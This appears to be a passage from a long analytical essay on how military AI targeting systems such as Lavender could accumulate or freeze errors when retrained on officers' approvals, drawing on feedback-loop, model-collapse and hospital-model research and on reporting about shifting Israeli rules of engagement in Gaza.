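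The investigation gives two examples of such reports being unreliable. A battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. The newspaper Haaretz found that only ten of 200 "terrorists" that one division reported killing could be verified as Hamas operatives. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

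Commanders also had a reason to report high numbers. Yossi Sariel sent his Unit 8200 subordinates a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed and presented it as a measure of success. Itzhak Brik, a retired general, said that measuring success by the number killed led people to lie about that number.

These examples concern the army's reporting in general and do not show how often Lavender was wrong. A total without names also can't be used as training labels, because engineers need to connect each label to a person's data. Training would be at risk from individual strike records that rest on the same assumption.

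Military intelligence keeps a more careful database. In May 2025 it held the names of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. A source said a specific piece of intelligence supported each death marked as certain. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so if the ministry's count included all 8,900, about 83 percent of the dead were civilians. Counting only the 7,330 certain deaths raises the civilian share to 86 percent.

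Both totals are uncertain. The database leaves out fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without joining either group. The ministry's count probably leaves out many dead. But the database total is fairly close to the two groups' own estimate. Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada in December 2024 that the groups had lost about 6,500 members, including political ones.

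The army's first reply to +972 Magazine and Local Call did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its response and called the figures incorrect. It did not explain what was wrong with them or why its answer had changed.

The 83 percent figure is the civilian share of deaths, not Lavender's error rate. If a strike kills one correctly identified fighter and five of his relatives, 83 percent of the dead are civilians even though Lavender made no error. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), which uses data from the conflict monitor ACLED for the months after March 2025, has the same limitation. A high civilian share can result from misidentification, permission to kill bystanders, or both.

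The investigation's sources said the list came from the armed groups' own documents, though the journalists could not verify this. If so, it is better evidence of membership than phone patterns. With the names, the army could check how many of the people it struck on Lavender's recommendation appear on the list, which would help it estimate the system's precision. It could also look up Lavender's scores for all 47,653 people to find members the system had missed. These checks would be fair only for people whose names engineers had not used in training.

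Even that test would leave some doubt. An old membership roll may include men who have left, and a missing name does not prove that someone was a civilian. A death marked as certain could be wrong if the supporting intelligence was a phone that went silent. Nobody outside the army can run the comparison, because the journalists obtained only the numbers, not the names or the intelligence behind them.

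### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Selective labels do more damage when they also determine where people look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this problem in software that uses crime records to direct police patrols. They imagined one officer covering two neighbourhoods, A and B, and represented the crime records as an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B.

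Each day, the officer draws a ball from the urn and patrols the neighbourhood it represents. He then puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if he found a crime. Crimes in the other neighbourhood add nothing to the urn, because he was not there to see them.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn never reliably learns this. The long-run share of patrols depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If crime rates differ even slightly, the loop runs away. With a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance in B, B eventually gets practically all the patrols. The reason is that new records depend on both crime and patrols:

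new B records ÷ new A records = (B balls ÷ A balls) × (B crime rate ÷ A crime rate)

When the urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, the expected ratio of new records is 1.1 to 1, which matches the true difference in crime. But once the urn holds 1.1 black balls for every red one, the officer also visits B more often. New records then arrive at a ratio of 1.21 to 1, and the imbalance keeps growing.

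Ensign and colleagues simulated the process with data from Oakland, California. Dividing patrols between two areas in proportion to estimated drug crime would have sent 56.7 percent to the busier one, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where police are, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Their correction discards a share of each place's records equal to that place's share of patrols. Suppose police spend 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and find a crime on 10 percent of days in either place. They record 90 crimes in A and ten in B. The correction drops 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, which leaves nine in each place and reflects their equal crime rates.

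For this solution to work, the police must know how likely they were to visit each of the two areas, and neither probability can be zero. The solution also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail without this assumption.

In targeting, profiles of people would replace neighbourhoods, and analysts' attention would replace patrols. The correction would then fail for two reasons. People below the threshold have no chance of review, and reweighting can't make up for records that nobody made. Analysts who approve most of the wrong recommendations they receive will also appear to find fighters in whichever profiles the system sends them.

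The comparison has limits. The urn learns about each neighbourhood separately, whereas a targeting model can apply what it learns from one group to similar people elsewhere. Informants and captured documents can also give armies information from places the system would not have sent them, as residents' calls can for the police. No published evidence shows that Lavender or Maven has entered a runaway loop of this kind.

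### When an arrest replaces the attack

An earlier Israeli system predicted attacks that its users then tried to prevent. Israel's domestic security agency began using it in January 2016 to try to identify Palestinians in the occupied territories who would attack Israelis without belonging to an organisation. Ramati studied the system in *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists?* (2025), a doctoral thesis. Ramati had defended Palestinians in Israel's military courts, including one whose case a judge described as an "artificial intelligence case".

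*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels, where a decision determines which outcomes anyone can see, from intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome. The mechanic either belongs to an armed group or doesn't when the analyst opens his file, but a 19-year-old who might stab a soldier next week may change his mind after a warning call from the agency. If he never attacks anyone, the agency's records will look much the same whether it stopped an attacker or threatened a harmless teenager. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention in bail cases also hides the outcome that a risk tool is supposed to predict.

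Ramati looked for other evidence that the people arrested had planned attacks. He used the defendants' number of Facebook friends and the reach and content of their posts to classify 104 indictments as products of the tool, though he could not confirm the classification with an outside source. None of the indictments mentioned a weapon, a suicide letter, a witness to a plan or a confession to planning an attack. The lack of confessions is striking because earlier research had found that 96.8 percent of the agency's investigations in the territories produced them.

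Ramati thinks the most likely explanation is that the tool was bad at identifying attackers. But investigators may have considered the Facebook posts enough, and stronger cases may have led to detention without trial, for which he had no files. The head of the agency's cyber unit suggested another possibility when he claimed that he could tell what was in a person's subconscious from 70 Facebook likes. If the tool identified attackers before they had formed a plan, a lack of evidence could never count against it.

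Convictions also would not show whether a defendant was about to attack. The charge in these cases was incitement, so a guilty verdict established only that the defendant's posts broke the law. An engineer who used convictions as labels would train the tool to find people who write such posts.

The agency's head said in 2017 that the tool had helped stop 1,100 attacks. A retired agent told Ramati that such totals depend on whether the agency counts everyone it warned or only those it arrested. Attacks did fall, but most of the decline, from 601 in October 2015 to 237 in December, came before the tool started work.

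The tool's training data also had gaps. The agency started with 149 attackers, of whom 22 survived. Five of the survivors had hurt anyone, and the others included a boy who laid a knife on the ground at a checkpoint because he wanted to go to prison. So when agents interviewed attackers to learn which warning signs mattered, they could hear mostly from people who had not carried out an attack.

The thesis also contains unusually direct testimony that an Israeli security tool learned from its users' reactions. Agents rated the relevance of its alerts, and their decisions went back into the system. "We continued teaching it all the time what we were really looking for," one retired agent said. Another agreed that the results became more relevant, but said the tool kept supplying about twenty names whether the situation was tense or calm. Agents judged an alert relevant if it looked right to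 them, and they usually could not find out whether the person would have attacked.

The agency had one advantage over Lavender's users, because the people its tool missed could reveal themselves by attacking. It could also have tested the tool without leaving suspects alone to see what they did, because the tool had not influenced attacks before January 2016. Engineers could have trained it on attacks from October and November 2015 and checked whether it gave high scores to the people who attacked in December, but Ramati reports no such test.

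## What repeated training on machine-influenced labels does

The Israeli agents who rated their tool's alerts were part of a data feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs shape the training data of its successor. An army creates the same kind of loop if its engineers use officers' approvals as labels. The evidence on the effects of these loops comes from mathematics, simulations and hospitals, not armies. Errors can grow, stay the same or shrink from one version to the next. This depends mainly on how many labels people still supply without the model's help, and on whether the model's mistakes are scattered or repeatedly affect the same kinds of people.

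### Mixing human and machine labels

The closest formal model to a targeting classifier comes from Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*. Engineers first train a model on examples that people have labelled, and then repeat four steps:

1. People label *m* new examples.
2. The current model labels another *k* examples.
3. Engineers add all of these to the training set and keep everything already in it.
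4. They train a new model on the larger set and put it into use.

Taori and Hashimoto assume that new examples always come from the same population, so the model affects only the labels. They consider this reasonable for photographs on the internet, because tagging software probably doesn't change what people photograph. The assumption fits a war less well, because people there change their phones and habits.

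They measured bias as the gap between how often the model gives a certain answer and how often that answer is right, for example the share of a town it labels as fighters compared with the true share. Suppose that training never moves the model's answers more than δ away from the labels in its training set. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the bias then stays within a fixed limit, however many rounds follow:

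bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*

The limit can be derived in a few steps. If the training set has a bias of *b* and the human labels have none, the machine's labels have a bias of *b* + δ, because the model adds δ to the bias it learned. The training set's bias stops growing when the new batch is as biased as the old data, so *b* = (*b* + δ) × *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*). Solving this gives *b* = δ × *k* ÷ *m*. The next model adds δ to this, which gives the limit above.

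If δ is 2 percentage points and an army adds 500 independent decisions and 500 machine labels per round, the bias can reach 4 points. It can reach 10 points with 200 independent decisions and 800 machine labels, and 40 points with 50 and 950, and it has no limit if the army adds no independent decisions.

The proof needs a condition that Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. The value of δ must hold for any set of labels the loop might produce and must not increase as the training set grows. They illustrate how this can fail with photographs of women who work in hospitals. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the likeliest answer labels every woman a nurse, so the next training set contains too many nurses. A model that answered "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would be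 wrong about more individuals, but it would keep the proportions right.

A targeting threshold works like the model that always answers "nurse". If 60 percent of the people with some phone pattern are fighters, and everyone with that pattern scores above the threshold, the system recommends them all. If officers then approve the whole group, the records label 100 percent of them as fighters. An army could hardly avoid this by recommending people at random, so it would have to rely on officers' rejections and on decisions made independently of the system to keep the proportions right.

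In experiments, the loop did almost no harm in one task and severe harm in another. The first task was classifying pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. The training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, the share it called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved in both cases, because a large training set with many machine labels was still more useful than a small one.

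The other task was to label the activity in a photograph and the sex of the person doing it. For activities that the dataset associated with women, such as cooking, about 70 percent of the human labels were "female", compared with 90 percent of the first model's. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and 95 percent when it supplied half. For activities associated with men, the model's labels shifted toward "male". Using human labels for half of every batch didn't prevent this, because a single round of training already shifted the labels by 20 points. With a shift that large, the formula's upper limit on bias is 40 points, which is more than the 30 points between 70 and 100 percent.

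The formula can also underestimate how much bias will grow. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model's bias and acknowledge that this estimate may be too low. In a test with a small language model that always searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks in its output rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, more than the formula had predicted. An army that measured a small δ when it first deployed a system would not know whether δ had stayed small.

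### When the model writes the whole example

Model collapse is better known than this result but less similar to targeting. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied models that produce text or images. Each new model learned from the previous model's output, so the loop replaced the examples as well as their labels.

Rare cases vanish first, for a simple reason. If a kind of example makes up a share *q* of what a model produces, the chance that a sample of *M* examples contains none is:

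(1 − *q*)^*M*

A kind of example that makes up one in 1,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. For a kind that makes up one in 100, the chance is about one in 23,000. In the simplest version of the theory, a model cannot produce anything missing from its training data, so each loss is permanent. Losses add up over generations until only one kind remains.

To test this, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into short blocks and had the model write a continuation of each, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when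 trained on no original text, but only slightly worse when each generation was also trained on a random tenth of it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the last generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

A targeting classifier receives new phone records every day from real people, including unusual fighters, and the training loop reuses only the labels. Shumailov's result therefore does not show that a system like Lavender would collapse. It applies more directly to language models trained on intelligence reports, if earlier models wrote some of those reports.

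Unusual fighters can still disappear from a classifier's labels, because analysts see only the people it recommends. Suppose an armed group has messengers who never carry phones, and informants have identified 100 of them. They make up 2 percent of an army's first list of 5,000 members. If the next 10,000 labels all come from recommendations based on phone records, none will be for a messenger, and the messengers' share will fall to 0.7 percent. The way the system selects people causes this decline, so a larger sample would not help.

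### Keeping the old data

In the harsher version of Shumailov's experiment, each generation's data replaced what came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new batch to the original data and all earlier batches. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors rose when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Models that generated molecular shapes gave similar results. With pictures of faces, errors grew slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces no longer had glasses or other accessories.

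They also proved a result for linear models, and this part of their work is closer to targeting because the inputs stay the same and only the answers are new. If *E* is the first model's error, the error after *n* rounds is:

- *E* × *n*, if each batch replaces the last
- *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), if the batches accumulate

By the tenth round, the error is ten times *E* with replacement and about 1.55 times *E* with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times *E*, because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing dataset.

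This calculation is a strong reply to the claim that models must decay once they learn from their own output. But its mistakes largely cancel out because they are random and have no preferred direction, unlike repeated mistakes about the same kind of person. Taori and Hashimoto also kept all the old data, and their model still ended up labelling 97 percent of the people in some categories female. An army that kept its first list of operatives would also keep any civil defence workers its engineers had put on it.

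### Reviewers who let some errors through

Shumailov's models were trained on all of their predecessors' output, but an army's officers can reject a model's recommendations. Even an imperfect reviewer may add a great deal of information. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) had a model generate up to 50 answers to each algebra problem. At least one answer was right for 60 percent of the problems, but the model's highest-rated answer was right for only 19 percent. The model often generated a right answer without rating it highest, so an outside reviewer who could identify the right answers would improve the data.

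Feng and colleagues then analysed real inputs with machine-made labels, which is the same arrangement as in a targeting classifier. A reviewer keeps some labels and discards the rest. If φ is the chance of keeping a correct label and ψ the chance of keeping a wrong one, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before review is below:

1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

Correct labels must therefore outnumber wrong ones after the review. The careful reviewer described earlier, who approves 95 percent of correct recommendations and 20 percent of wrong ones, would meet this condition on a list with up to about 83 percent wrong recommendations. For the hurried reviewer, who approves 99.5 percent and 92 percent, the limit is about 52 percent. On a list that is only 20 percent wrong, either reviewer's labels would produce a perfect model.

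That conclusion is far too optimistic for targeting. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a simple kind of classifier, and a reviewer who keeps or rejects each example independently of the others. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating machine labels as merely noisy ignores how the errors relate to the features. If a system lists 500 rescue workers as fighters, all 500 labels are wrong, so that group has no correct "fighter" labels to outnumber the errors that survive review, even if the list as a whole is 80 percent correct.

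A newer AI model would not necessarily be a better reviewer. Feng and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 language model was worse than its predecessor, Llama 2, at selecting good summaries of news articles from those Llama 2 had written.

Yi and colleagues asked what happens in the long run when the reviewer has a consistent bias. In their model, an example has features *x* and a numerical answer *y*. The reviewer has a belief θ about how the two are related, and accepts the example if:

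|*y* − *x*·θ| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ

The left side is the gap between the answer and what the reviewer expected. The right side is the gap the reviewer tolerates. A smaller *r* means a stricter reviewer, and σ allows for ordinary noise. Retraining on the accepted examples can improve the model at first, because the review removes extreme answers. After many rounds, however, the model settles on θ, the reviewer's belief, even if the truth is somewhere else. It reaches θ however strict the reviewer is, though strictness changes how fast.

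The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained a model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. By the end, the digits it generated looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 pictures. Without the filter, the digits became badly distorted.

The theorem covers models that predict numbers, so applying it to a classifier is an analogy. The analogy suggests that officers who share a loose definition of "operative" could improve a targeting model for a while and then entrench their definition in it. Requiring more evidence for each approval would not help if the evidence showed only that a man worked for a Hamas-run ministry. The early improvement might also persuade commanders that the process was safe to continue.

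### Hospital models that doctors had followed

The use of predictive models in hospitals is closer to targeting than any of these experiments, because a professional acts on the prediction before the label exists. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive painkillers instead of treatment and die because of it. The hospital's records then show a correct prediction. Similarly, if a targeting model wrongly recommends a mechanic as a fighter and a human approves the recommendation, the error can be recorded as a positive label, even though the man is still a mechanic.

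The simulation used records of about 31,000 patients at one American hospital, roughly a tenth of whom had died. After training a first model, the researchers fed it new records in batches. Whenever it wrongly predicted a death, they changed the label to "died" with a probability that represented the doctor's trust. They then updated the model and reset its threshold, aiming for a 20 percent false-positive rate on the labels they had.

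When doctors trusted the model completely, the true false-positive rate on a separate set of test patients kept climbing. With one common kind of model, the AUC, a standard measure of quality, stayed level even as false positives rose. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who survived, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The wrong labels left that ranking almost unchanged but shifted the line between predicted deaths and predicted survivors, so the model wrongly predicted death for more survivors. An army that tested only how well its system ranked people could miss a similar rise in false positives.

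False positives rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only 50 to 90 percent of the time. Making trust fall as false positives increased helped with one kind of model but not another. The simulation also gave doctors an advantage by using uncorrupted records to set their trust. Officers who see a system's mistakes recorded as successes would not have that warning of rising errors.

Without the loop, a model that engineers updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but with the loop it did worse. Training only on the past year's records was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new records system. Armies face the same pressure to use recent data, but discarding old labels removes those that people made before the targeting system existed.

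*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, a second paper by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), examined the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. They found that updating the model more often made no significant difference if engineers kept all the data, but did more harm if engineers dropped older records. So if any of the 150 wartime updates Yoav mentioned involved retraining, whether his unit kept its older labels would matter more than how often it retrained.

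The threshold also affected later models. The setting with the best initial balance of precision and recall had a false-positive rate of 19 percent. A stricter setting, at 9 percent, started slightly worse but led to better models in most later years. On days when Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold to get more targets, they would also have added more wrong labels to any training set that included their approvals.

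In the simulation, the model deteriorated less when half of the wrong labels were removed at random than when a stricter threshold halved the false positives. A stricter threshold removes only borderline mistakes and leaves those with the highest confidence scores. This result supports human review, provided reviewers also catch some of the high-confidence mistakes.

Software has trouble finding such mistakes once they enter the training data. Adam and colleagues tried three methods of finding wrong labels. On a set of credit records, none did better than chance at finding labels the model had corrupted, probably because those labels match what the model already predicts. On the hospital data in both papers, a cruder remedy worked best, which was to discard every new record for which the model predicted death and train on the rest. An army could likewise leave out everyone its system had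 recommended and train on members it found by other means, though it would then have far fewer labels.

These simulations assume that people usually follow the model's output. Evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of 100 consecutive alerts. The researchers used their observations to estimate that each round of retraining would change the AUC by less than 2 percent, although the changes would add up over time.

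CHARTwatch contaminates its data in the opposite direction. A correct alert may lead doctors to save the patient, and the record then looks like a false alarm. The next model, trained on that record, then rates similar patients as safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that when a new score replaces one that already guides treatment, its predictions no longer match the real risks. The Israeli tool that predicted attacks had this problem, but Lavender does not.

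One medical finding does carry over to armies that use several tools. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports on a study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which retraining could help at first and then make a model worse. It adds that a tool for predicting one condition can spoil the data for a tool that predicts another. For example, doctors who act on sepsis warnings also prevent deaths, which changes the records that a later mortality model would learn from. In targeting, an army might list a man's house as a military objective because Lavender had marked him. A model that recommends buildings could then learn from that listing, even if nobody had ever retrained Lavender on approvals.

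### A toy calculation

A simple formula shows how the share of human labels and the quality of review work together. It is an invented illustration, not an estimate for any real system:

next error = *h* × human error + (1 − *h*) × *a* × current error

Here *h* is the share of new labels that come from independent human decisions. The rest come from the model, and one round of review and training on them multiplies the model's current error by *a*. If *a* is 1.1, a 10 percent error in the model becomes 11 percent in the part of the next model that depends on machine labels.

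The table assumes that people make mistakes in 5 percent of cases, that the first model does too, and that *a* is 1.1.

| Human share of labels | Error after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 9.3% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 10.8% | 34.0% | Does not settle |

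The error settles only if (1 − *h*) × *a* is less than 1, and it settles at *h* × human error ÷ (1 − (1 − *h*) × *a*). With *a* at 1.1, the human share *h* has to stay above about 9 percent. Cutting that share from 50 to 20 percent raises the eventual error by less than three percentage points, but cutting it from 20 to 10 percent raises it by more than 40.

All four armies would look alike after the first round, because a check of 300 cases could not distinguish an error rate of 5.3 percent from one of 5.5. The standard error at this rate is about 1.3 percentage points. A commander could reasonably conclude from one successful retraining that human labels were no longer needed.

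The value of *a* matters at least as much as the human share. The careful reviewer cuts the share of wrong labels from 20 to 5 percent, a factor of 0.25, while the hurried reviewer cuts it only to about 19 percent, a factor of 0.94. If training then increases the labels' error by a fifth, *a* is 0.3 for the careful reviewer, and the error shrinks even without independent decisions. For the hurried reviewer, *a* is about 1.13, and the error grows without limit unless independent decisions supply more than about 11 percent of the labels.

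If *a* is below 1, machine labels can have fewer errors than human ones. With *a* at 0.9 and a human share of 5 percent, the error settles at 1.7 percent, about a third of the human rate. This improvement isn't reliable, because *a* probably wouldn't stay constant. Yi and colleagues' result suggests that improvement stops once the remaining mistakes are those the reviewers share.

The formula treats each model as learning only from the latest batch, so it exaggerates the speed of decay for an army that keeps its old data. It also assumes that errors multiply, whereas Taori and Hashimoto assume that each round adds at most a fixed amount of error, which is why their limit exists for any human share above zero. Nobody has published measurements that show which assumption fits a targeting system better.

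A sharp threshold also appears in a more detailed model. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) studied a classifier that accepts or rejects applicants, for example to a college. The college retrains the classifier on a few human labels and many machine labels, while applicants change their behaviour to get in. If the human share is low enough, the classifier ends up accepting everyone. In several datasets this tended to happen with one human label for every 20 machine labels.

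The result does not transfer directly to targeting, because people want a college to accept them but do not want to be targets. Reversing that incentive suggests that fighters who learn to look like civilians would fall below the threshold. If engineers counted everyone below it as a civilian, the next model would learn to classify people with the fighters' new habits as harmless. The system would then miss more and more fighters while still recommending civilians as targets if they happened to have the fighters' old habits.

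### Telling drift from frozen error

Three outcomes are possible when a targeting system learns from its own recommendations. Its errors may drift, with each version making more mistakes than the last or making them about new groups of people. They may freeze, with every version repeating the same mistakes. Or the retraining may be harmless self-training, where extra machine labels maintain or improve the model's accuracy, as in the experiment with dogs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model learned from its own noiseless predictions. This helped at first by smoothing out quirks in the original data, but after enough rounds the predictions shrank to zero.

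Frozen error is easy to overlook because nothing changes. If officers approve whatever the system recommends, the next model learns the previous model's answers. In the toy formula, this means *h* is 0 and *a* is 1, which keeps the error at its starting value.

The army's records would look reassuring in all these cases, because the model would agree with the officers' approvals. Adam and colleagues warned in 2022 that corrupted labels can make a declining model appear to improve. The following observations would be more useful than these records.

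| Observation over several versions | Drift | Frozen error | Harmless self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on recent cases that analysts judged without the system | Rises | Stays the same | Stays low or falls |
| People wrongly recommended | More of them, or new kinds | The same kinds each time | Few, with no common pattern |
| Effect of retraining without the approvals | Fewer errors | Little change until engineers also correct the first list | Little change, or slightly more errors |
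| Agreement with officers' approvals | High | High | High |

Analysts would have to choose the cases in the first row from both above and below the threshold. Engineers would also have to score each version at the threshold that officers actually use, since the hospital simulation showed that false positives can rise while the ranking stays stable.

In 2020, Adam and colleagues proposed a warning sign that takes less work to check. Engineers calculate what share of recorded positives the model had predicted, then compare that share before and after deployment. If it jumps, the predictions may be creating the labels. In targeting, the share would probably jump even if the system were not getting worse, because analysts stop finding members whom the system does not recommend. The test could therefore show that the labels depend on the system, but not whether the system was getting worse.

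Another test is to retrain the model on corrections. Suppose analysts reject 40 men like the mechanic, whose contacts with fighters were about car repairs. After retraining, the scores of other mechanics should fall. But if the training set also contains 900 hasty approvals of men with the same pattern, 96 percent of the labels for that pattern will still be "fighter", and the scores will hardly move. That would point to frozen error, and engineers would also know which approvals to remove.

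An increase in recommendations for one group, such as police officers, is harder to interpret because the model may have drifted or more police officers may have joined the fighting. Engineers could train two new versions on the same recent data, one with the approvals and one without them. If only the version with the approvals recommended more police officers, the feedback loop would be the more likely cause. If both did, analysts would have to investigate some of the officers.

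For a system like Lavender, frozen error seems more likely than runaway growth if engineers kept the first training list and added approvals to it, because old labels slow any change and hasty approvals mostly repeat the existing scores. Drift becomes more likely if engineers train mainly on recent data, or if officers keep lowering the threshold and approving the people who then qualify. The public record doesn't show which of these Unit 8200 did, if any. Its engineers could check for drift by comparing old versions of the model, if they saved them, on cases that analysts had judged without seeing a score.

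## Labels that record temporary rules of engagement

Testing old versions of a model on independently judged cases works only if the analysts were all answering the same question. In a war, commanders can change that question within days by rewriting the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines these as military directives on "when, where, how, and against whom" forces may use force. A careful analyst who has never seen the model's scores will still give different answers under different orders, and a label that records only "approve" doesn't show which orders applied.

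### Three answers in one approval

An approval to strike a person combines three answers, and different events can change each of them.

| Answer | Question | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does he belong to the armed group? | He joins or leaves, or new evidence appears |
| Legal judgment | May anyone lawfully attack him? | His role changes, or army lawyers read the law differently |
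| Permission | May this officer attack him here today, at this expected cost to civilians? | New orders, a different house, a different hour |

Permission also depends partly on the law, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, but orders can be stricter. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, explains that rules of engagement are not statements of law, and that commanders also set them for reasons such as keeping public confidence. The IDF (2024) similarly told The New York Times that, because of policy considerations, its directives "supplement and further restrict" what commanders do.

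Peter Gersten, who ran an American drone operations cell in 2001, told the trade publication Defense Daily that on October 7 of that year his team had "100 percent identification" of the Taliban leader Mullah Omar as he left his house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four people were around Omar. Gersten took them for bodyguards but could not prove it. If an engineer had treated every refusal as meaning "not a member," the training data would have wrongly labeled Omar a civilian.

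For people with features *x*, a model trained on approvals learns the product of all three answers:

P(approved given *x*) = P(member) × P(lawful target, if a member) × P(permitted, if a lawful target)

Each term on the right also describes people with features *x*. Suppose that 60 percent of the men in each of two groups are fighters, all of whom are lawful targets. Men in one group live alone, and the orders permit 90 percent of proposed strikes on its fighters, so the group's approval rate is 54 percent. Men in the other group live with large families, and the orders permit only 20 percent of proposed strikes on its fighters, so the rate is 12 percent. If phone records reveal household size, the model will score the men who live alone more than four times as high, although both groups contain the same share of fighters.

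Now suppose a new order allows more civilian deaths per strike, so officers may carry out 80 percent of the strikes on men with large families. The approval rate for strikes on these men rises to 48 percent. A model trained on the new decisions would quadruple their scores, even though they are no more likely to be fighters than before.

### How the Israeli rules reportedly moved

After October 7, 2023, the Israeli army decided to make every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. This changed what the army permitted more than it changed the facts or the law. One of Abraham's sources, an officer called A., said international law clearly permits killing a Hamas soldier. But Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which summarises the New York Times investigation of December 2024, reports that the army had previously attacked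 rank-and-file militants only when they were alone outside. The new order let it attack them at home among relatives and neighbours.

The army also reportedly broadened its definition of "operative" at times, which changed who counted as a member. On days when they were short of targets, officers lowered Lavender's threshold. A lower threshold flags more people by mistake, but it doesn't change any labels until someone reviews the extra people.

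The limit on civilian deaths seems to have changed most often. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. Earlier limits had ranged from zero to five, according to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024). The army also removed a daily cap on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. From November 2023, it halved the limit for low-level targets, though the rules remained far looser than before the war.

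One of Abraham's sources put the limit for a junior target at 20 and another put it at 15. The senior officer B. said it was 15 in the first week, when officers "almost" ignored civilian harm, and then fell to five. According to B., the lower limit made attacks very difficult, "because if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it", and the army then raised it again.

The table applies these accounts to an invented junior fighter who has 12 civilians in his house.

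| Period | Reported limit for a junior target | Could a mid-ranking officer approve the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None, or at most five | No |
| First week | 15 or 20 | Yes |
| After about a week | Five, according to B. | No |
| Some time later | Higher, but B. gave no figure | Only if it was at least 12 |
| From November 2023 | Ten, if the army halved a limit of 20 | No |

The man belongs to Hamas throughout, and the evidence against him stays the same.

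The Times investigation gives B.'s account some support, since it drew on its own interviews. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* says the investigation "confirms and deepens" the reporting by Israeli outlets. But the published summaries don't mention a drop to five, so B. is the only source for that detail. The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said its methods remained lawful.

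The IDF also denies that it attacked people by category. It says its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm "in relation to each specific strike, and not categorically". Abraham's sources said the limits applied to all suspected junior militants, with no case-by-case weighing.

A fixed casualty limit could in principle coexist with individual assessments. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a defence of the Israeli campaign, argues that a casualty limit only determines how senior an officer must be to approve a strike. An officer whose strike falls within the limit must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive, because the limit does not determine whether an attack is lawful.

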